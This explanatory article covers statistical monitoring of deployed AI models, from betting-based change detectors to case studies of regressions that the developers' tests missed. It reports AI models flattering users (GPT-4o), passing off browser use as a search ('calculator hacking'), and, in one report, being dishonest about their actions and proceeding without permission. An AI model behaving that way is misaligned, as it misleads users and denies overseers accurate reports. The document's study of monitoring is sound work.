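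Shafer (2019), in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication*, explains the problem in terms of money. A scientist tests 20 factors at the 5% level, and only the last gives a significant result. This is like placing 20 bets of $1, each with a 5% chance of paying $20. The scientist has staked $20 and won $20, and breaking even is not evidence. A win counts as evidence only if the bet was declared before the outcome.

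One remedy is to split the data. *A Witness Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2021) uses one part to learn a *witness function*, which gives each observation a score that should be higher after the change. It uses the other part to test whether the average score has risen. The test is more likely to detect a change when the score's signal-to-noise ratio is higher. For the family of functions the paper studies, the best witness weights the difference between the two samples by the inverse of the noise covariance, as the optimal fingerprint does. However, a single split uses some of the data only for learning, and a monitor that has to raise an alarm quickly needs those data for testing too.

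Betting uses every note both to learn the pattern and to test for a shift. The monitor first scores a new note with a function learned from earlier notes, then adds the note to the data from which it learns the next function. The function can change every round because the monitor scores each note only with a function fixed before that note arrived.

### A fair game

Imagine a gambler who bets that the data have changed. Each round has four steps:

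1. Using past data only, the gambler chooses a scoring function with values between 0 and 1.
2. The next observation arrives. The *return* r is its score minus the function's average score at baseline.
3. The gambler receives one new unit of money and bets everything, so the wealth M becomes (1 + M)(1 + λr), where λ sets the size of the bet.
4. If M has reached 1/α, the monitor raises an alarm.

Zhou and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so one observation can multiply the wealth by at most 1.5 and cannot reduce it to zero. The new unit of money is needed because nobody knows when the change will happen. Without it, a gambler who lost heavily before the change would have little left to bet afterwards.

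The next table shows five invented rounds with restaurant reviews. The scoring functions are yes/no questions, with yes scoring 1 and no scoring 0. At baseline, 52% of reviews mention the restaurant's ambiance, and we assume that 30% mention its prices.

| Round | Question | Answer | Return r | 1 + 0.5r | Wealth M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambiance? | Yes | +0.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| 2 | Ambiance? | No | −0.52 | 0.74 | 1.66 |
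| 3 | Prices? | No | −0.30 | 0.85 | 2.26 |
| 4 | Ambiance? | Yes | +0.48 | 1.24 | 4.04 |
| 5 | Ambiance? | Yes | +0.48 | 1.24 | 6.25 |

If nothing has changed, the average return on either question is zero, so switching between them gains nothing on average. The wealth still rises by an average of one unit a round because of the new money. If ambiance mentions rise to 88%, a gambler who always asks about ambiance earns an average return of 0.36, and the wealth typically grows by about 17% a review. Starting from nothing, it reaches 300 after roughly 25 reviews.

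A larger bet would make the wealth grow faster here. With λ = 1.44, a yes would multiply the wealth by 0.88/0.52 = 1.69, and a no would multiply it by 0.12/0.48 = 0.25. These are the likelihood ratios whose logarithms Page's CUSUM adds up. This bet gives the fastest possible long-run growth, about twice the rate with λ = 0.5. But a gambler has to know the size of the change to choose it, and a large bet on the wrong question loses money quickly.

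### The false-alarm guarantee

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) provides the general theory. An *e-detector* is a running total that is never negative and whose expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is no greater than the expected number of rounds so far. The gambler's wealth qualifies because each round adds one unit and fair bets don't change the wealth on average.

At a false alarm, the wealth is at least 1/α. Its expected value at that moment can't exceed the expected number of rounds, so the average run length is at least 1/α. With a threshold of 300, the monitor runs for an average of at least 300 observations before a false alarm. This guarantee holds for any way of choosing the scoring functions from past data, even if they work badly.

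The data need not be normal or independent, as long as the expected return, given everything seen so far, is never positive before the change. Shin and colleagues applied the theory to the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the team's average margin was initially −1 or worse. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the monitor detected an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James rejoined the team.

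An e-detector also limits early false alarms, which an average run length alone does not. For example, a monitor that is equally likely to raise a false alarm at the first observation or the 600th has an average run length of about 300, but a 50% chance of a false alarm at the first observation. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector's chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most tα, where α is 1 divided by the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 300, the chance within 30 observations is at most 10%.

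### What the 30 calibration notes do

The game is fair only if the monitor subtracts each scoring function's true baseline average, which a hospital doesn't know. Zhou and colleagues estimate it from a *calibration set* of 30 notes written before monitoring begins. Whenever the monitor adopts a new function, it scores the same 30 notes with it and averages the scores. The monitor must never learn the function from these notes, because it could then find one that happens to score them low, and ordinary new notes would seem to show a change.

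This makes the guarantee *asymptotic*. They prove that the average run length is at least 1/α as the calibration set grows without limit, but they give no bound for 30 notes. For a yes/no question with a baseline rate of 52%, the average over 30 notes has a standard error of 9 percentage points. If the calibration set happens to show 43%, the game favours the gambler even though nothing has changed, and the wealth grows by an average of 4.5% a round, not counting the new money.

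The evidence that 30 calibration observations are enough comes from simulations. With 2,000 unchanged streams in each setting, the average run length fell short of its target only with ten calibration observations and a target of 10,000. At a threshold of 300, false alarms came at about the same times with 30 calibration observations as with a perfectly known baseline. But each simulated stream had its own calibration set, so the results are averages over lucky and unlucky sets. A hospital has only one set, and an unlucky one could produce many more false alarms than the average.

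Zhou and colleagues also tested monitors on unchanged streams of real restaurant reviews and bird photographs, and the average run lengths were consistent with the targets. They didn't run this check on clinical notes or on the monitors that use a language model. They argue that the guarantee extends to those monitors because the language model affects only the choice of features, which it bases only on past observations.

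### How the monitors learn

The first of three learning monitors uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image. Each round, it picks the date that best separates earlier from later observations, then trains a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The output of this classifier becomes the next scoring function. If the noise is normal and has the same covariance before and after the change, the ideal weights are C⁻¹g, so the monitor is in effect estimating the optimal fingerprint from the stream. Because there are few observations, each with hundreds of numbers, the classifier needs a penalty that keeps the weights small, which serves a similar purpose to shrinkage in climate studies.

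The second monitor works the same way, but first compresses each embedding into 32 features, of which only three are active for any observation.

The third uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to propose yes/no questions. The model lists key phrases for each past observation, and a clustering program groups the phrases into 25 topics. The monitor finds the topics whose frequency seems to have shifted most, and the model writes questions about those topics and answers them for every observation. The monitor keeps up to four questions and trains its classifier on the answers. A change that might be spread over hundreds of embedding numbers then shows up in a few metrics, which helps when the change is simple enough to put into a question.

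A combined monitor averages the wealth of the embedding monitor and the question monitor. An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so the false-alarm limit is unchanged. If only one monitor's wealth is growing, it must reach twice the threshold to raise an alarm, which takes about five more reviews at the growth rate in the restaurant example. Averaging therefore lets the monitor search for several patterns at once with little extra delay. LIGO does the same with its template bank, but here the monitor learns the patterns itself.

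No monitor places bets until it has collected enough data to learn from. This takes 30 observations for reviews and photographs and 75 for clinical notes.

### Three experiments

In the first two experiments, the researchers created the change. Each stream had 50 observations from before the change and up to 300 from after it. The researchers raised the share of reviews that mentioned ambiance. For photographs of seabirds, they raised the share of birds with yellow bills in some streams and white crowns in others.

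The clinical notes covered a real model update. On 25 February 2026, the scribe's vendor updated its model for rheumatology without saying what it had changed. The researchers used the section on the patient's current illness from 300 notes written in the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation was the list of differences between the scribe's draft and the note the doctor signed.

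The table leaves out a benchmark monitor that used the true difference between the average embeddings before and after the change, which nobody would know in practice.

| Data | Change | Fastest monitor | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Ambiance mentions, 52% to 88% | Questions | Combined |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills, 17% to 64% | Combined | Questions |
| Bird photographs | White crowns, 30% to 95% | Combined | Questions |
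| Clinical notes | Scribe update | Combined and embedding | – |

On the reviews, the question monitor soon learned to use questions about ambiance and was only slightly slower than the benchmark. On the clinical notes, all the learning monitors were substantially faster than those with a fixed pattern, but the question monitor was no longer the fastest. The update had made the drafts shorter and changed their structure, and a change that broad is clear in embeddings but hard to capture in four yes/no questions.

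The questions were still useful afterwards, because they suggested what had changed. Across 18 streams, the monitor ended with 72 questions, 46 of them about unnecessary content in the drafts or its removal. On average, the answer to these 46 was yes for 79% of notes before the update and 60% after. The true drop may be smaller than 19 points, because the monitor chose questions whose answers seemed to shift in these same notes. Rheumatologists also reported that the drafts were better organised and had less irrelevant material.

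Using the language model cost about $14 for a stream of 250 notes, or five cents a note.

### A correct description that made a slow monitor

For comparison, Zhou and colleagues built a fixed monitor from a written description of the true change. They embedded two sentences, one describing a typical restaurant review and the other a review that comments on ambiance or decor. The monitor scored each review by how closely its embedding aligned with the difference between those two embeddings. It was slow to detect the change, even though it was built to look for it.

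The benchmark monitor was fast with the same embeddings and alarm procedure, so the problem must be the chosen direction. A sentence about a review differs from a real review, which mentions ambiance in passing among remarks on food, service and price. A larger share of such reviews therefore moves the average embedding in a direction that may have little in common with the one given by the two sentences. If the chosen direction has a correlation of only 0.3 with the best one, after allowing for noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 30% of its best value. By the square-root rule, the monitor then needs 11 times as much data.

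The same method worked better for yellow bills, where the sentences were "a photo of a bird" and "a photo of a bird with a yellow bill". The fixed monitor was about as fast there as the learning monitors that used embeddings. The image experiment used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, so captions may work better for pictures than descriptions do for reviews. But for white crowns, the fixed monitor was again much slower than the learning ones.

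An operator who can name a likely fault therefore still has to measure g, for example by embedding real reviews that mention ambiance and others that don't, then taking the difference between the two average embeddings. Even the benchmark may not be the fastest possible monitor, because it used this difference as its weights without correcting for noise.

### Limits in a working hospital

The method assumes that the notes are independent of one another. The researchers built this into the experiments by drawing each stream from a pool of notes, which breaks up any runs of similar notes from the same doctor or the same week. They drew the 150 later notes in each stream from a pool of only 190, so repeated streams largely reuse the same notes.

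In a real clinic, the order of notes matters because doctors edit very differently. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of another group of doctors, found that the average share of AI-drafted words a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Suppose the monitor has learned a scoring function that scores one doctor's notes 0.3 higher, on average, than the calibration set. The wealth would then grow by about 15% with each of that doctor's notes, and 27 in a row could take it from zero to 300 even though the scribe hadn't changed. The exact theory allows for such dependence if the monitor subtracts the average expected for that doctor on that day, but a fixed calibration set supplies only an overall average. Xie notes that users also adapt to a model's earlier responses, so doctors may change how they edit as they get used to the scribe.

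The study covers a single update, which seems to have improved the drafts, and the researchers knew its date. The study doesn't show how quickly the method would detect a harmful change. The researchers also didn't compare the notes with those of a department whose scribe stayed the same, so staffing, the season or doctors' habits could explain some of the difference between the two periods.

A question can also track something that only accompanies the cause. In some of the white-crown streams, the language model generated a question about whether the bird had a dark head, which is close to the opposite of the real change. In the notes, fewer deletions could mean that the drafts had improved or that doctors were checking them less carefully. The rheumatologists' comments support the first explanation, but the edits alone can't show which is correct. An unannounced update to the language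 model that answers the questions could also set off an alarm.

The limit on scores protects the gambler from ruin, but it also restricts how much one observation can count. Even if every note earned the highest possible return, the wealth would take 12 notes to grow from zero to 300. The method therefore suits changes that affect many notes and would miss a rare but dangerous error. It also cannot detect errors that doctors don't correct. If a doctor overlooks the error in "Continue tacrolimus", the signed note has the same words as the draft, so there is no edit to score.

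## Three changes in deployed chatbots that the developers' tests missed

The UCSF researchers had to infer from doctors' edits what a vendor had changed in its scribe. Chatbot developers know what they changed and when, and they can test a new version before releasing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have still released changes that made their chatbots noticeably worse. In each case, the company's own tests missed or underestimated the problem, and users' reactions helped reveal it.

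### GPT-4o: no metric for flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, and finished on Friday.
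- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of watching usage and user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several kinds of check that the update had passed. Offline tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users and sensitive topics such as suicide. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version while OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert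 testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because the trial users liked it.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. Its fuller account adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those that had earned a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

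The new reward also made the A/B test less informative, because the test relied partly on the same kind of rating. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings will probably get more of them, whether by helping people or by flattering them.

A more sycophantic model and a more helpful one could look almost the same on OpenAI's metrics, with better ratings and similar scores in mathematics. The optimal fingerprint could not reliably separate these two causes, because no set of weights can do so when the patterns are the same. A broad test would have shown that something had changed, but every model update changes something. OpenAI needed a new measurement, as climate scientists did when they added data from the upper stratosphere. For example, it could have given the model prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan and counted how often the model approved.

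The testers' unease was the only pre-launch evidence of a problem, and OpenAI says it should have paid closer attention to it. How much weight the unease deserved depends on how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI has not published.

By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on a fixed set of conversations fell 64%, from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In random samples of live answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. The two measurements agree, which is encouraging, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same scorer produced these results, they have the same weakness as the thumbs-up ratings in April.

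### Claude: three faults at once

OpenAI noticed its problem within three days, partly because the update reached everyone. Anthropic took much longer in August 2025, when three faults in its servers each affected some of the requests to its Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these details:

| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Models | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
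| Routing error | 5 August | From 4 September | Sonnet 4 | Requests went to servers set up for much longer texts |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | 2 September | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, or code had obvious errors |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next token |

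The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. This is higher than the share of requests that were misrouted because each person sends many requests. For example, if each request independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. The actual errors were not independent, because once a request had reached the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there too. As a result, some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

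Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), listed two faults on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. The company published its full report on all three faults on 17 September.

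Anthropic gives several reasons for the delay:

- Its tests did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- It relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.
- The faults caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.
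- When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

The dates were also of limited use in telling the faults apart. The second and third began within about a day of each other, and Anthropic reversed the changes behind them two days apart on some models. The symptoms were more distinctive, since a misrouted request would not normally put Thai characters in an English answer. The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The bug had stayed hidden until August, when Anthropic removed an earlier workaround that had masked it.

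### How unaffected requests hide a fault

If a model normally completes 80% of requests and a fault reduces this to 50% for 1% of requests, the overall success rate falls by only 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 percentage points, because the other 99% are unaffected.

The result of a single request, scored 0 or 100, has a standard deviation of 40 points. As in the example with two metrics, a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection needs a total signal-to-noise ratio of 2.49. If the operator knows the baseline exactly, the number of requests needed is

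(2.49 × 40 / 0.3)² ≈ 110,000

An operator who could test only the affected requests would be looking for a fall of 30 points:

(2.49 × 40 / 30)² ≈ 11

Eleven affected requests arrive in about 1,100 requests of ordinary traffic, so isolating them cuts the traffic needed by a factor of 100. (The formula is rough for such small samples. An exact calculation gives 17 affected requests, or 1,700 in total.)

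In general, if s is the share of requests affected, the pooled test needs traffic in proportion to 1/s², while a test on only the affected requests needs traffic in proportion to 1/s. Anthropic did not publish the true loss, so the next table applies the same invented 30-point loss to three of the shares it reported, including the peak on Amazon's Bedrock platform.

| Affected share | Overall fall | Requests for the pooled test | Total traffic if the affected requests are known |
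|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (Bedrock, peak) | 0.05 points | 3,400,000 | 6,100 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, initial) | 0.24 points | 170,000 | 1,400 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 4.8 points | 430 | 70 |

When the affected share rose from 0.8% to 16%, the number of requests needed for the pooled test fell by a factor of 400.

A service with millions of users can collect 170,000 requests quickly, so sampling noise alone doesn't explain a delay of weeks. The success rate also varies from day to day as the mix of traffic changes, and collecting more requests per day doesn't average this out. If this daily variation has a standard deviation of half a percentage point and is independent between days, a fall of 0.24 points takes about 27 days to detect, while a fall of 4.8 points can be detected in a day.

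The operator must also be able to tell whether a live request succeeded, which requires user ratings or an automatic scorer. Fixed test questions avoid that difficulty, but they will miss the misrouting if engineers send them to a separate, correctly configured server.

### Searching for the affected slice

The operator usually doesn't know which requests a fault affects. The obvious solution is to divide the traffic into slices, such as platforms, models, server types or user groups, and test each one. The tests must then share one limit on false alarms. The simplest method, the *Bonferroni correction*, gives each test the permitted false-alarm rate divided by the number of slices.

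The table shows the cost when exactly one slice contains all the affected requests and nothing else. As before, these requests are 1% of the traffic and lose 30 points.

| Slices tested | Threshold (standard deviations) | Affected requests needed | Total traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the right one) | 1.6 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 21 | 2,100 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 30 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 40 | 4,000 |

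Searching 1,000 slices takes less than four times the traffic needed when the right slice is known, and far less than the 110,000 requests the pooled test needs. With 100 slices, an exact calculation gives 41 affected requests instead of 30. The threshold rises slowly with the number of tests, as it does with LIGO's template bank.

It is difficult to divide the traffic in the right way. Suppose the slice that best matches the affected requests has 10% of the traffic and contains all of them, but 90% of its requests are unaffected. Its success rate then falls by only 3 points. Detecting this drop takes 11,000 total requests if the operator knows which slice to test, or about 30,000 if the operator has to search 100 such slices. Slicing doesn't help if the fault affects every slice equally.

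Dividing Anthropic's traffic by platform would have helped somewhat, since misrouting affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud. Dividing it by server type would have isolated the misrouted requests completely, if the operator had compared short requests on both types.

When only one slice can change but nobody knows which, an operator can run a separate CUSUM on each and raise an alarm when any of them crosses the threshold. *Quickest Changepoint Detection in General Multistream Stochastic Models* (2023) credits this method to Alexander Tartakovsky. A fault may instead affect several slices, each too weakly to raise an alarm alone. Adding up all the evidence brings in noise from the unaffected slices, so Xie and Siegmund (2013), in *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection*, give weak evidence less weight. They guess the share p₀ of slices that a change would affect, and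 add up

log(1 − p₀ + p₀ × exp(evidence))

over all slices, after setting any negative evidence to zero. With p₀ = 0.1, a slice with evidence of 5 contributes 2.8, but a slice with evidence of 1 contributes only 0.16. Their method performs well even when the guess for p₀ is somewhat wrong. However, it assumes that the slices are independent, so an operator would first have to remove the traffic noise they share.

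Another approach is to limit the share of flagged slices that are false alarms, instead of the chance of any false alarm. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) compares several such rules. One, called alpha-investing, works better when the operator tests the most suspicious slices first. A log of recent changes would be a good guide to the order. After the traffic change on 29 August, for example, an operator could have started with the affected server groups.

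Slicing can make an A/B test more sensitive, but it can also bias the result. Chen, Liu and Xu explain in *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) that LinkedIn prefers to analyse only the users whom a change could have reached, because including the others weakens the test. But about 10% of LinkedIn's experiments of this kind used to be biased, often because the change altered who was in the slice. In one experiment, LinkedIn tested job recommendations on members who weren't actively looking for work. The better recommendations led some of them to view more jobs, so LinkedIn's software reclassified them as active job seekers and removed them from the experiment. Similarly, if users abandon a chatbot after bad answers, the conversations that continue may make the fault look milder than it is.

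Finding every affected observation can also take a lot of work. *Improving precision of A/B experiments using trigger intensity* (2024) proposes checking a sample instead, which introduces a bias inversely proportional to the sample size.

OpenAI used slicing to explain why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI measured this only because a safety researcher had noticed the words and asked for them to be included in a check. The rise did not seem alarming at the time because the words were harmless in any single answer.

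After a larger increase in goblin mentions with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared groups of users. People who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, which made mentions about 78 times as frequent in their responses as in everyone else's. This led OpenAI to a training reward for the Nerdy style that tended to favour answers with creature words. The habit had also spread to answers without that setting, so removing the setting alone would not have ended it. OpenAI found the cause months after the first warning.

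### Claude Code: different changes for different users

The next problem at Anthropic affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API through which other software reaches the models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces six weeks of complaints to three changes:

| Change | In effect | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
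| Caching bug | 26 March to 10 April | Sessions on the same two models after an idle hour |
| Instruction to write briefly | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. In the "high" setting, the model sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic made "medium" the default. Its tests had shown that medium gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the decline. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium, and after five weeks it restored the old default.

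The second change was meant to save time and money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The program was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude continued to work but had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug also seems to have used up customers' usage allowances faster.

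The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trials by Anthropic's own staff. An ordinary end-to-end test never leaves a session idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce inside the company, and finding the cause took more than a week. But Anthropic could have known in advance which sessions to check, because the change was designed to affect only those that had been idle for an hour. A monitor could have compared those sessions before and after 26 March without searching any others.

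The third change was an instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, unless the task needed more detail, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction.

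A drop of this size is easy to miss. If the 3% means three percentage points and the normal success rate is 80%, a test with 500 independent tasks per version has only about a 31% chance of detecting the drop, at a 5% one-sided false-alarm rate. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 2,300 tasks per version. Running the same tasks on both versions and comparing the results task by task could reduce this number considerably.

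The broader search could have found a drop by chance, since at least one is likely to appear if enough tests are run. Anthropic did not publish how many tests it ran or the uncertainty of the result. A similar drop in two models makes chance a less likely cause, although the two results would not be fully independent if both models were tested on the same questions. The 3% also comes from one test, so it isn't an estimate of how much worse Claude Code became for the average user.

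The three changes looked to users like a single vague decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the symptoms depended on when people used the product and which features they relied on. It also mentions an outside audit of 6,852 session files that found broadly matching symptoms. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not at first reproduce the problems or separate the complaints from normal variation. Complaints can rise even when a model hasn't changed. Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response, according to Fortune (2026).

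The changes were easier to separate by date than those in 2025. The first two overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after Anthropic had fixed the second. With a reliable daily metric, an operator could have represented each change as a pattern over time, set to 1 while it was in effect and 0 otherwise, and estimated the three effects together. Climate scientists use patterns in the same way to separate the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols. The brevity instruction lasted only four days, so the estimate of its effect would still have been very uncertain unless the effect was large compared with the daily noise.

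### What the companies changed

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to announce even small updates.

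In September 2025, Anthropic said it would develop tests that better distinguish working from broken versions, and run tests continuously on the servers that customers use. The continuous tests directly address the routing error. Anthropic also added a check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. By the following spring, the company could immediately confirm that the API and the servers behind it were working properly, but the server tests could not be expected to catch faults in Claude Code itself.

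The remedies of April 2026 therefore concern the product around the model. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the product's hidden instructions. Changes that might make the model less capable would also go through a longer trial period and reach users gradually. A gradual release, like updating one server region first, lets developers remove much of the traffic noise. It does not remove dilution, so a bug that affects only idle sessions could still go unnoticed unless someone examines those sessions separately.

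OpenAI has since developed a more systematic check called *deployment simulation*. It takes real conversations from an earlier model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. An automatic scorer then counts undesirable behaviour. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the predicted rates typically differed from the rates after release by a factor of 1.5. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

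*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares simulating deployment with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before. When the real rate of a type of forbidden content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests. But for GPT-5.4, simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

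Its largest error for that model was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. A simulation that does not reproduce the live servers would also miss faults like Anthropic's routing error.

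They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between models. Updates, including changes to hidden instructions, may explain part of that variation. If so, an operator who treated it all as baseline noise would set the thresholds too high.

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had said in 2025 that deception was among the problems that could block a launch.

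A later update to GPT-6 Luna, the model for ChatGPT's free users, made its answers less flattering and, on OpenAI's health questions, about 12% shorter. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that the version of 29 October made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six of OpenAI's measures, although fewer than the model from August. Its score on the health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI published these results on the day it released the update, so this time it had measured the decline before release.

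## Public daily tests of a coding agent

Users of an AI product rarely see the developer's internal test results, so some outsiders run their own daily tests and publish what they find. One of them is Marginlab, which has no ties to the large AI developers. It started its tracker because of Anthropic's September 2025 report on the three server faults, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*.

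Each day, Marginlab gives Claude Code about 50 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. For each task, the agent has to change a project's code to pass hidden tests without breaking anything that already works. Marginlab runs the public version of Claude Code with nothing added, so the pass rate reflects both the model and the *harness*, the software around the model.

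### The January alarm

In late January 2026, the tracker showed a pass rate of 54% over the past 30 days, against a baseline of 58%, and marked the drop as statistically significant. The pass rate on one day was 50%, but that drop was not significant because a score from 50 tasks varies widely by chance.

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, replied that the company had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and removed it on 28 January. This fault can't explain much of the drop. The public chart went back to 8 January. Even if the monthly figure covered only those three weeks, a three-day fault would have had to lower the pass rate by about 30 points each day to reduce the average by four points.

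The drop is less certain than the label suggests. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the thresholds that the tracker used a little later: a change of 13.8 points for 50 tasks, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The first is almost exactly 1.96 times the standard error of one day's score, so it does not allow for error in the baseline. A four-point drop over 1,400 tasks has a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.0 if the baseline is exact, 2.1 if the baseline also comes from 1,400 tasks, and 1.4 if it comes from 350. The drop is significant in the first two cases but not in the third.

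### How long a small drop stays hidden

With a pass rate of 58%, the standard error of one day's score is

√(0.58 × 0.42 / 50) = 0.070, or 7 points

A one-sided 5% test therefore needs (2.49 × 7 / 3)² ≈ 34 days to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall, even if the baseline is known exactly. The table shows results for shorter periods.

| Days of testing | Smallest fall detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 3-point fall |
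|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 points | 11% |
| 4 | 8.7 points | 22% |
| 7 | 6.6 points | 31% |
| 28 | 3.3 points | 74% |

Anthropic's brevity instruction was in place for four days in April 2026. If it lowered the pass rate by three percentage points, a tracker of this size would probably have missed the drop, because a CUSUM designed to detect a fall of that size, with one false alarm a year, would have taken 29 days on average to detect it.

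A co-author of the original SWE-bench suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs a day would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points, so a three-point fall could be detected in about a day. But Marginlab estimated that its 50 daily tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day through Anthropic's API, so 1,500 would cost at least $3,000. Marginlab ran its 50 tasks on a $200-a-month subscription instead.

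### Why repeated tasks are less noisy

The formula above assumes that each day's tasks are a fresh random sample. If the tracker repeats the same tasks, their difficulty doesn't vary from day to day, and the only noise left is whether the agent happens to pass each one. The variance of the daily score is then the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, divided by 50, where p is each task's own pass rate.

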